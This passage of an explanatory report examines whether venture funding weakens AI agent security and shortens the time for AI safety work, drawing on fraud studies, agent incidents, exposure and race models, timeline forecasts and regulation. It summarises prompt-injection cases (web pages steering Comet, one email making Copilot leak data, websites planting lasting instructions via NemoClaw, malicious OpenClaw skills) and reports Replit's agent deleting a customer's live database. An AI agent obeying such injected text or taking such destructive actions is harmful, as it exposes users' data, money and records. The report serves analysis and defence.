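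If a startup delayed its agent's launch by six months, it could limit the agent's permissions and have outsiders test it, but it still couldn't eliminate prompt injection. The delay would therefore mostly limit the damage from a successful attack.

### Fraud at venture-backed companies

No published study seems to compare the security of venture-backed companies with that of similar companies. The closest evidence is about fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether venture-backed companies commit more of it than others, using about 4,100 companies that had recently listed on US stock markets. Newly listed companies all face the same disclosure rules and close scrutiny, so any difference in detected fraud is less likely to be the result of one group being watched more carefully.

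Between 2002 and 2023, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced a shareholder fraud suit within two years of listing, compared with 3.4% of the others. These figures exclude dismissed suits. After adjusting for industry, year, size and earlier growth, the researchers estimated the gap at 4.4 percentage points. It was statistically significant only from 2013 onward.

They also tested whether the kind of founder who attracts venture money is simply more likely to commit fraud. They used the amount of venture capital in each company's home state around the time it was founded to predict whether it would have venture backing, and the gap remained. The test assumes that a large local supply of venture capital doesn't encourage fraud in some other way.

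Hot markets seem to make fraud more common. In a separate analysis of private startups, Dyck and colleagues found that a startup was 27% more likely to commit fraud later if valuations in its industry were one standard deviation higher when it raised its first round. When they used flows into buyout funds to isolate the effect of extra money, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had done, the estimate rose to 139%. These estimates are so far apart that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Dyck and colleagues have since expanded their sample of fraud cases from 614 startups to 654, and the newsletter StrictlyVC reports a figure of 19% for startups launched in overheated markets.

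Venture-backed companies seem to misbehave more in one measurable way, although fraud is rare. Of the startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.9% had ever been involved in a detected fraud case.

In the same study, startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control. If investors caused fraud by demanding growth at board meetings, one would expect the opposite. Investor pressure could still be the cause if it comes from the need to raise another round, which a founder feels whoever sits on the board. Dyck and colleagues found more fraud at startups with high valuations and suspect that founders were struggling to meet expectations, but larger and more valuable startups are also more likely to get caught.

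Fraud is a poor measure of security because lying to investors is deliberate and illegal, while a founder can skip a security test legally and with good intentions. Shareholders also tend to sue after a share price collapses, so young venture-backed companies may be sued more often simply because their shares collapse more often.

### Other reasons to release an agent early

Startups may have weak security because they are short of people and experience. *We are a startup to the core* (2022), an interview study of security and privacy practices at Turkish software startups, notes that startups have less staff, money and time than larger companies and face more uncertainty. It also cites research on developers of connected devices in China, who often did several jobs at once and relied heavily on other people's open-source code. A developer who writes the product, answers customers and runs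 the servers will probably neglect security even without pressure from investors.

If startups neglect security because they can't afford it, venture funding should help, since a funded startup can hire a security engineer. If they neglect it to meet investors' growth targets, funding should make security worse. Both could be true of one company, because a seed round can pay for its first security engineer and also commit it to reaching a Series A within 18 months. A comparison of funded and unfunded startups would then measure only the net effect, so finding no difference wouldn't prove that investor pressure is harmless.

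Customers are also rushing to adopt agents. The venture firm Notable Capital and the bank Morgan Stanley surveyed security chiefs at more than 100 large companies, according to Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)*. Of the companies that responded, 71% already used agents in production, and more than half described their security for such tools as early-stage or immature. These groups must overlap, so at least a fifth of respondents were running agents with security they considered early-stage or immature.

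Notable invests in security startups, so its survey deserves the same caution as the vendors' incident surveys. Still, these were large companies that could have waited. The survey doesn't establish why they went ahead. They may have feared falling behind competitors, or the agents may have saved enough money to seem worth the risk.

Competition among large technology companies is another possible cause. Microsoft, Google and Meta already have millions of customers, and whichever gets its agent into daily use first may be hard to displace. They also push other companies to move faster. A founder who has never taken venture money but expects Microsoft to release a rival product in the spring has as much reason to hurry as one who needs to raise a Series A.

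### OpenClaw

The best-known agent to have spread without venture funding is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025. He had no sales targets to meet and no funding round to raise. The foundation that now runs OpenClaw says he built it as a weekend project because he was annoyed that it didn't exist. The foundation also claims 4.5 million new installations a week. Those can't all be new users, since that would be 234 million people a year and one person can install the software many times, but OpenClaw has clearly spread widely.

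OpenClaw spread before it was secure. It can have access to email, calendars and messages, and anyone who can get it to read their text can attempt prompt injection. One of its maintainers warned early on that it was too dangerous for people who didn't know how to use a command line. Users can add "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular tasks, and criminals have exploited this. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported that two of the malicious skills installed programs that steal information from Apple computers.

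OpenClaw shows that an agent with weak security can reach a huge number of people without venture investors behind it. Investor pressure could still be a cause of weak security in other agents. But a free agent can also spread faster than a paid one because nobody has to approve a purchase, and many of its users have no security team.

Steinberger had his own incentives, since a popular project brings its creator attention and job offers. In February 2026 he wrote on his website, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI, which already sponsored OpenClaw. Only the project's first few months are therefore a clear example of an agent developed without outside funding.

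OpenClaw's security work became more thorough after it had sponsors. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the software as part of an OpenAI initiative and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Two were high severity and none were critical, and the project has fixed all the ones it could act on. Several involved permissions that did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. The auditors also recommended checking permissions throughout a long task, so that an agent stops using a file or account as soon as the owner withdraws access. The repairs are useful but came about ten months after the first release. In version 2.0, released in August, users still had to turn on the sandbox that isolates untrusted code.

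### Agents from large companies

Large companies have also released AI tools with serious weaknesses. Over the weekend of May 31, 2026, someone took over a White House Instagram account from the Obama years by asking Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for a password reset link. The tool sent it without checking that the email address belonged to the account, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). Websites have needed this check for as long as they have offered password resets. Meta had plenty of money and experienced security staff, and it didn't need to impress venture investors.

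*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reports a flaw in the network settings of NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw agents. A malicious website could reach the program running the AI model on a user's computer and change the template that the program wraps around every request. The attacker's instructions would then stay in place after the user left the website.

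The table sets these cases beside some that came up earlier.

| Product | Who paid for it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity, a venture-backed startup | Text on web pages could steer it |
| Replit's coding agent | Replit, a venture-backed startup | It deleted a customer's live database |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | One email could make it leak data |
| Account recovery tool | Meta | It did not check who owned an email address |
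| NemoClaw | Nvidia | Websites could plant lasting instructions |
| OpenClaw | Its creator, later sponsors | Criminals distributed malicious skills |

An agent can clearly be insecure without venture funding. But six well-known cases can't show whether agents with venture funding have more security problems than those without it. Researchers and reporters concentrate on popular products, so they find more flaws in them, and a small startup's agent may have worse flaws that nobody has looked for.

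OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised more venture money than almost anyone, made three of the four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found a safety report. Publishing a report doesn't make an agent secure, and both companies are much larger than a typical startup, but their need for investors hasn't stopped them from disclosing more than most of their competitors.

A fair comparison would give agents from all three groups the same tasks, access and attacks. It would also have to separate the agent's security from the model's, because a startup that uses a model from Anthropic inherits that model's resistance to prompt injection. The most informative comparison is between funded and unfunded startups of the same age and size, because if funded startups did worse than Microsoft, their inexperience could explain the whole difference.

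### When a buyer's security review slows a release

Customers can force a startup to take security seriously by refusing to buy until it does. *DASP* (2022), a study of how companies adopt secure ways of writing software, found that while startups are still working out what customers want, they deal with security only if their target customers demand it. The finding is about software startups in general, but it suggests that an AI agent's security could depend heavily on who its first customers are.

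The founder with the insurance agent could reach $3 million in annual revenue by selling to ten large insurers at $300,000 each, or to 100 small brokers at $30,000 each. A large insurer has a security team that might ask her to fill in a long questionnaire, let outside testers attack the agent and limit what the agent can access before anyone signs a contract. If the review takes four months, it uses about a quarter of the typical time between funding rounds for AI startups. The brokers have nobody to do such a review, so she can start selling to them at once.

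A founder selling an AI agent to insurers and brokers might sensibly start with the brokers and postpone the security work until she has a Series A. The insurers' strict reviews would then protect only the insurers, while the untested agent went to the brokers, who are least able to judge it. The reviews would delay its release only if enough of her potential customers insisted on them, or if brokers refused to buy an agent that no large insurer had approved.

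A review can also come too late. Most organisations in the Token Security survey had discovered agents they didn't know about. If a review starts only then, reviewers have to justify taking away a tool that people already rely on.

Many buyers ask for a certificate because they can't test every product themselves. American companies often request a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a supplier's controls, such as those over who can see customer data. One version covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a more demanding version covers how they worked over several months. Even an accurate report of either kind may give the buyer almost no information about whether a sentence hidden in a repair bill can make the agent pay a false claim, because the accountant examines how the company is run and does not have to attack the agent.

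Certificates are still useful for ordinary risks such as stolen passwords, which have caused some of the largest agent-related breaches. But they replace real testing when the buyer mainly wants proof of having checked, or when the startup changes its model or adds new tools after the assessment. An insurer could get better evidence by asking for the results of recent test attacks on the version of the agent that will be deployed, with the permissions it will have.

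Investors can sometimes influence the signals that buyers use. *Beyond Funding* (Gurun, Liu and Xiao, 2025) compared startups' apps on Google's and Apple's app stores before and after Google Ventures invested in the startups. Relative to the Apple versions, the Android versions' average rating rose by 12% and their bug-related reviews fell by 77%, although the apps had not improved. The paper attributes this at least partly to selective removal of reviews. Few investors are tied to the store that sells a startup's product, so this probably isn't common, but it is a good reason not to judge a startup's security by its public ratings.

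### Venture money for agent security

Investors are also funding AI security. It was the largest category of US cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter of 2026, making up close to a quarter of them, and all but one of the companies in it were building ways to secure agents. Its share rose to more than a third in the third quarter, when Zorz reports that most of the companies were also working on securing agents.

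Larger companies are also buying such startups. In July the security company Cyera announced a deal to buy Oasis Security at a $1 billion valuation, and two days later Okta, which manages logins, said it would acquire Permiso. Both buyers wanted technology for securing AI agents. If the market works as its supporters hope, insecure agents create demand for protection, investors fund companies that provide it, and the gap closes without anyone having to slow down.

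The figures come from DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies and benefits when others want to invest in them too. It took the deals from PitchBook but sorted them into categories itself. But DataTribe also reported that cybersecurity seed deals fell for two quarters in a row, which is unlikely to attract investors. It says the fall may be normal variation.

The fall in cybersecurity seed deals was small enough that agent security probably still grew. Suppose there were 100 cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter, 24 of them for AI security. If the total then fell to 95 and AI security's share rose to 34%, it would have had 32 deals, a third more than before. But seed deals across all industries meanwhile reached their highest level in about three years, so cybersecurity's share of all seed deals fell.

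Much more money goes into building AI than into protecting it. Riccio (2026), in *Emerging Tech Indicator*, counted early investments by 15 of the most successful venture firms in the last quarter of 2025. The firms took part in 53 AI deals worth $5.3 billion and 15 information security deals worth $643 million. The AI deals were worth about eight times as much, or five times as much without a single $2 billion round for the laboratory Reflection AI. Nobody knows the right ratio, but it doesn't have to be anywhere near one to one, because one good security product can protect thousands of agents.

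Security startups are also subject to fashion. Products that manage identities for people and software were not among the five largest categories of cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter, but they tied for second in the third, when Cyera and Okta announced their purchases. Investors may have been copying the latest big exits. They may also have seen the same demand that Cyera and Okta saw, and some of the seed deals were probably under negotiation before July. Founders can also relabel ordinary identity software as agent security, so the number of deals may overstate the amount of new work.

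Even a good product takes time to have an effect. A startup that raised its seed round in September 2026 might have something to sell in 2027, and customers would then have to install it. Organisations have been slow to adopt zero-trust network access, for example, which checks who someone is before letting them reach a company's internal systems. More than four in five call it essential, but only 17% have fully adopted it, according to Help Net Security. Cost, the effort of switching and other priorities have held it back for years.

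Security startups also sell mainly to the companies that use agents, so a developer can leave its customers to pay for protecting the agent. A separate product can block a suspicious payment or limit which files an agent can reach, but it can't redesign the agent to keep untrusted text away from the part that makes decisions. Investors also haven't worked out whether controls for agents can be added to companies' existing identity systems or will require something new.

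One of the most effective measures, giving agents only the access they need, may not require a new product. In figures DataTribe published for the second quarter, organisations that did this had incident rates below 20%, compared with more than two thirds for the rest. Careful organisations probably take other precautions too, which would account for some of the difference. But most companies could start restricting their agents' access with software they already own. The main work is deciding what the agent is allowed to do for each job.

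## What this means for the time available to make AI systems safe

Each time a company leaves a new agent with wide access, it adds to the number of agents working without adequate defences. That number depends on how soon people use agents widely and how soon adequate defences cover the agents in use. A venture boom can speed up both, since investors fund both agents and the companies that protect them.

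### A simple model of exposure

Exposure is the amount of deployment, added up over time, that adequate defences do not yet cover. It depends on how quickly deployment and defences each grow. In an invented example, suppose the use of agents rises evenly from nothing to its full level over *D* years, and the share of those agents with adequate defences rises evenly from none to all over *S* years, where *S* is at least as long as *D*.

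With *D* = 4 and *S* = 6, a quarter of the eventual agents are in use after one year, and five sixths of them are unprotected. Unprotected agents therefore equal about 21% of full deployment at that point. Adding up this percentage over all *S* years gives:

exposure = *S*/2 − *D*/2 + *D*²/(6*S*)

Exposure here is 1.44, equivalent to running every agent without defences for 1.44 years. A boom that cuts *D* to two years raises exposure to 2.11 if full protection takes as long as before. To keep exposure from rising, the boom would also have to bring full protection within about 4.6 years.

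| Case | *D* (years) | *S* (years) | Exposure | Damage if agents grow more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | 4 | 6 | 1.44 | 100 |
| Boom speeds up deployment only | 2 | 6 | 2.11 | 117 |
| Boom speeds up both | 2 | 4.6 | 1.44 | 48 |
| Deployment takes a year longer | 5 | 6 | 1.19 | 88 |
| Defences finish a year sooner | 4 | 5 | 1.03 | 47 |

The last column shows total damage if the damage an unprotected agent can do doubles every year, with the first case set at 100. On that assumption, the boom looks less harmful than it does in the exposure figures. All the extra exposure from faster deployment comes in the first four years, when agents can do less damage, so total damage rises by only 17%. Finishing the defences a year sooner cuts the damage by more than half, while deploying a year more slowly cuts it by 12%.

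If security funding produces defences that work and that customers install, a boom that shortens both timelines halves the damage, which could reassure people who favour booms. Nobody has measured whether the funding produces such defences.

The model also leaves out what developers learn from deployed systems. They discover some weaknesses only when attackers exploit them, so faster deployment might shorten *S*. More capable agents could lengthen it, because a defence built for one generation of AI models may fail on the next. If no complete defence against prompt injection is ever found, *S* has no end. Leaving a tenth of agents permanently unprotected would add 0.1 to exposure every year.

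Adding up exposure also treats a thousand small thefts like one disaster of the same total size. That is reasonable for an agent that pays insurance claims, since insurers can usually recover from bad payments, but it works poorly for irreversible harm.

### How investors' money speeds up frontier AI

For frontier AI, the main worry is that a lab might build a system it cannot control. A lab can run such a system on its own computers before any customer sees it, so the speed of commercial deployment is a poor guide to how much time is left. Researchers need to know how to control such a system before a lab builds it, and investors affect how soon a lab can build one mostly by paying for computing power.

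The most capable training runs cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year. If AI investments earned too little revenue, that growth would slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

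*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would affect AI agents' time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

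In their model, computing power helps in two ways. Labs use some of it to train models and some to run experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Since computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If growth in computing power halves, time horizons take 14 months to double instead of seven. Going from a day's work to a month's work (167 hours) takes about 4.4 doublings, so an agent would need about five years to get there instead of two and a half. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that agents will be able to do month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029.

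They tested part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because the models in each family share algorithms but used different amounts of computing power. Time horizons rose with computing power roughly as predicted, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not call this evidence decisive, and it covers only two model families.

The more serious limitation is the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve. If the limit is instead researchers' work, and AI can do that work, progress could speed up even without new computers. A funding collapse would then add much less time than the formula suggests.

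Labs also need computing power for safety research, so more money could help with that. But each lab decides how to divide its computing power, and no fixed share of an investor's money is set aside for safety.

### What race models assume

Competition may also affect how carefully labs use their money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

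The teams also dislike losing to one another. Their enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is extra danger in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

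*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the chance to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Fundraising can add to this danger, because labs attract investors partly by publishing benchmark results and sales figures, which rivals can also read.

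A venture boom that pays for more labs would therefore usually make the race more dangerous. But more labs can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

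Most of the money in the 2026 boom has gone to a few labs, so the boom may have raised the stakes more than it raised the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that one winner takes everything and that precautions always slow a team. But so far several labs have sold similar models at the same time, and some precautions help sales, because a large insurer will pay more for an agent it can trust. A single winner would become more likely if a small lead in AI research let one lab pull rapidly away from the others.

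### How soon the danger might arrive

In November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system good enough that a lab would rather keep it than employ the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

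Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Several simple extrapolations from this give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives early 2027 when adjusted to fit METR's estimate.

This estimate depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues have also changed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026),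 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later they said their model had given less than a 4% chance to what METR found, and they could not yet explain why it had been wrong. Changing their minds was reasonable, but they could be surprised again, in either direction.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading agents. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags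 far behind invention in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, largely for safety reasons.

This argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts. It is less persuasive for personal agents, because millions of people can install something like OpenClaw without asking anyone's permission. It is also not very reassuring about the labs, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it.

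If Lifland and colleagues are right, researchers may have about a year to learn how to control a superhuman AI researcher, and the funding of application startups hardly matters for that problem. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, there is more time, and society should spend much of it on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. An agent startup's funding cycle then matters much more, because it affects what organisations adopt and how well they can defend it.

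### What a bust would do

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq reached a record on October 6 and was nearly 12% below it by November 5, after a one-day drop of 5.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, lost at least half their value in that month, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors worried about financing and political limits on data centres. The selling continued, and the Nasdaq 100 lost over 4% on November 25, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026).

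This was a fall in share prices, and venture funding may not follow. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI's economics, points out that shares can crash without investment in computing falling much. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion that same quarter. But the labs depend on interconnected financing through which trouble could spread. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and to need still more money in 2027.

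A bust would not remove the agents that companies already use. Take the first case in the exposure table and suppose the bust comes after two years, when half of the agents are in use and a third of those are protected. What happens next depends on what stops for a year:

- If deployment stops and security work continues, exposure falls from 1.44 to 1.24.
- If both stop, it rises to 1.78, because the existing agents spend another year without new defences.
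- If security work stops and deployment continues, it rises to 2.06.

A funding slowdown makes deployed agents safer only if companies keep doing security work. Companies that are short of money may cut security budgets and replace staff with agents to save on wages. An agent startup that closes could leave behind passwords and access rights that nobody cancels.

Established security companies might get through a bust quite well. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that shares in the security company SentinelOne jumped on December 4, when the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, because it had sold more than expected and raised its forecast for the year. One company's gain on one day is weak evidence, though. Young security startups are probably in more danger, since early-stage deals are the ones that have fallen in past recessions.

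A bust would probably slow frontier training. The investment bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk, Reuters reported. A lab can also cut its spending on new training runs much faster than it can get out of a data centre lease.

Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article on earlier crashes, concludes that a crash would likely delay the most advanced AI. It adds that the delay might be uneven, because companies with enough cash could buy computing power at "cents on the dollar" and might even speed up their own research. They would have to act quickly, because AI data centres may stay useful for only three to five years, whereas railways lasted for generations. A crash could therefore leave fewer labs in the race, with one or two of them further ahead.

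A crash in AI shares could give safety researchers more time, but it could also reduce their funding and leave fewer of them with jobs, because many donors to safety research hold much of their wealth in those shares.

### When the rules apply

An amendment in force since July 2026 has given companies more time to comply with the EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules require systems to have logs, human oversight and adequate cybersecurity, which are among the defences AI agents most often lack.

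Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Date | What applies | To whom | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | The six companies | No |
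| January 31, 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards for internal controls | The six companies | No |
| December 2, 2027 | EU high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Developers and users of those systems | Yes |
| August 2, 2028 | EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Developers and users of those systems | Yes |

The EU postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. That is almost exactly the typical gap between funding rounds for an AI startup. A startup that raised its seed round in August 2026 can sell a hiring agent, show investors its growth and raise its Series A at about the time the duties begin.

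The EU had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. Enforcing vague duties in 2026 might have produced more paperwork than security. The dates also matter less than which uses the law lists as high-risk. An agent that pays car damage claims probably does not count as high-risk, even though it reads letters from strangers and can send them money.

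The American commitments come sooner but cover only six companies, none of which is a young application startup. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, these voluntary audits are the only items in the table that would take effect in time to influence how a lab builds a superhuman AI researcher.

### What investors, buyers, insurers and regulators could change

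Venture funds already pay out money in stages, and they could make one stage depend on security. A fund might hold back part of a seed round until outside testers had attacked the company's AI agent and the founder had fixed the worst problems. This would give the founder a reason to do the work before the Series A. But a founder with several offers will probably take one without this condition, especially in a boom. Large limited partners could ask every fund they back to include it, but a condition that applies everywhere can easily become another test that founders learn to pass without improving security.

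Buyers can act sooner than anyone else. They can give a new agent very little access, watch it for a few months and then give it more. A trade association could pay for one round of test attacks on behalf of a hundred small brokers, although the results would soon be out of date if the startup switched to a new model.

Insurance companies could charge less to businesses whose agents have limited permissions and a working way to undo mistakes, so good security would produce a visible saving. But insurers have few reliable figures for losses from agents, and many losses may happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $2 million loss. It expects to pay $40 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $60 million. If every company's agent uses the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the expected cost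 is still $40 million, but the insurer has a 2% chance of owing $2 billion. A cautious insurer might refuse to cover agents at all, which would leave victims worse off.

Regulators could base their rules on what an agent can do. An agent that reads text from strangers and can also move money or delete records might need outside testing and a small trial before wider release, whatever industry it works in. Such rules would have covered the car insurance agent that the EU's list probably omits.

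Such a rule would burden startups more than large companies. If testing cost $200,000, a startup charging $30,000 a year would need a year's revenue from seven customers to cover it, while the expense would be negligible for Microsoft. Kapoor and colleagues raise a broader objection to rules that slow adoption. They accept that delay can provide valuable time but think it does harm when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This objection applies less to a trial with a clear way to pass than to a ban, though regulators would have to keep revising the tests as attackers found new methods.

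None of these measures would do much about a lab that builds a dangerous system for its own use. To address this risk, Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development, followed by an international agreement. They want all labs to take part because one that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Governments would then have to check that nobody was training in secret, and a pause would be expensive for labs that have already promised to pay for years of computing power.
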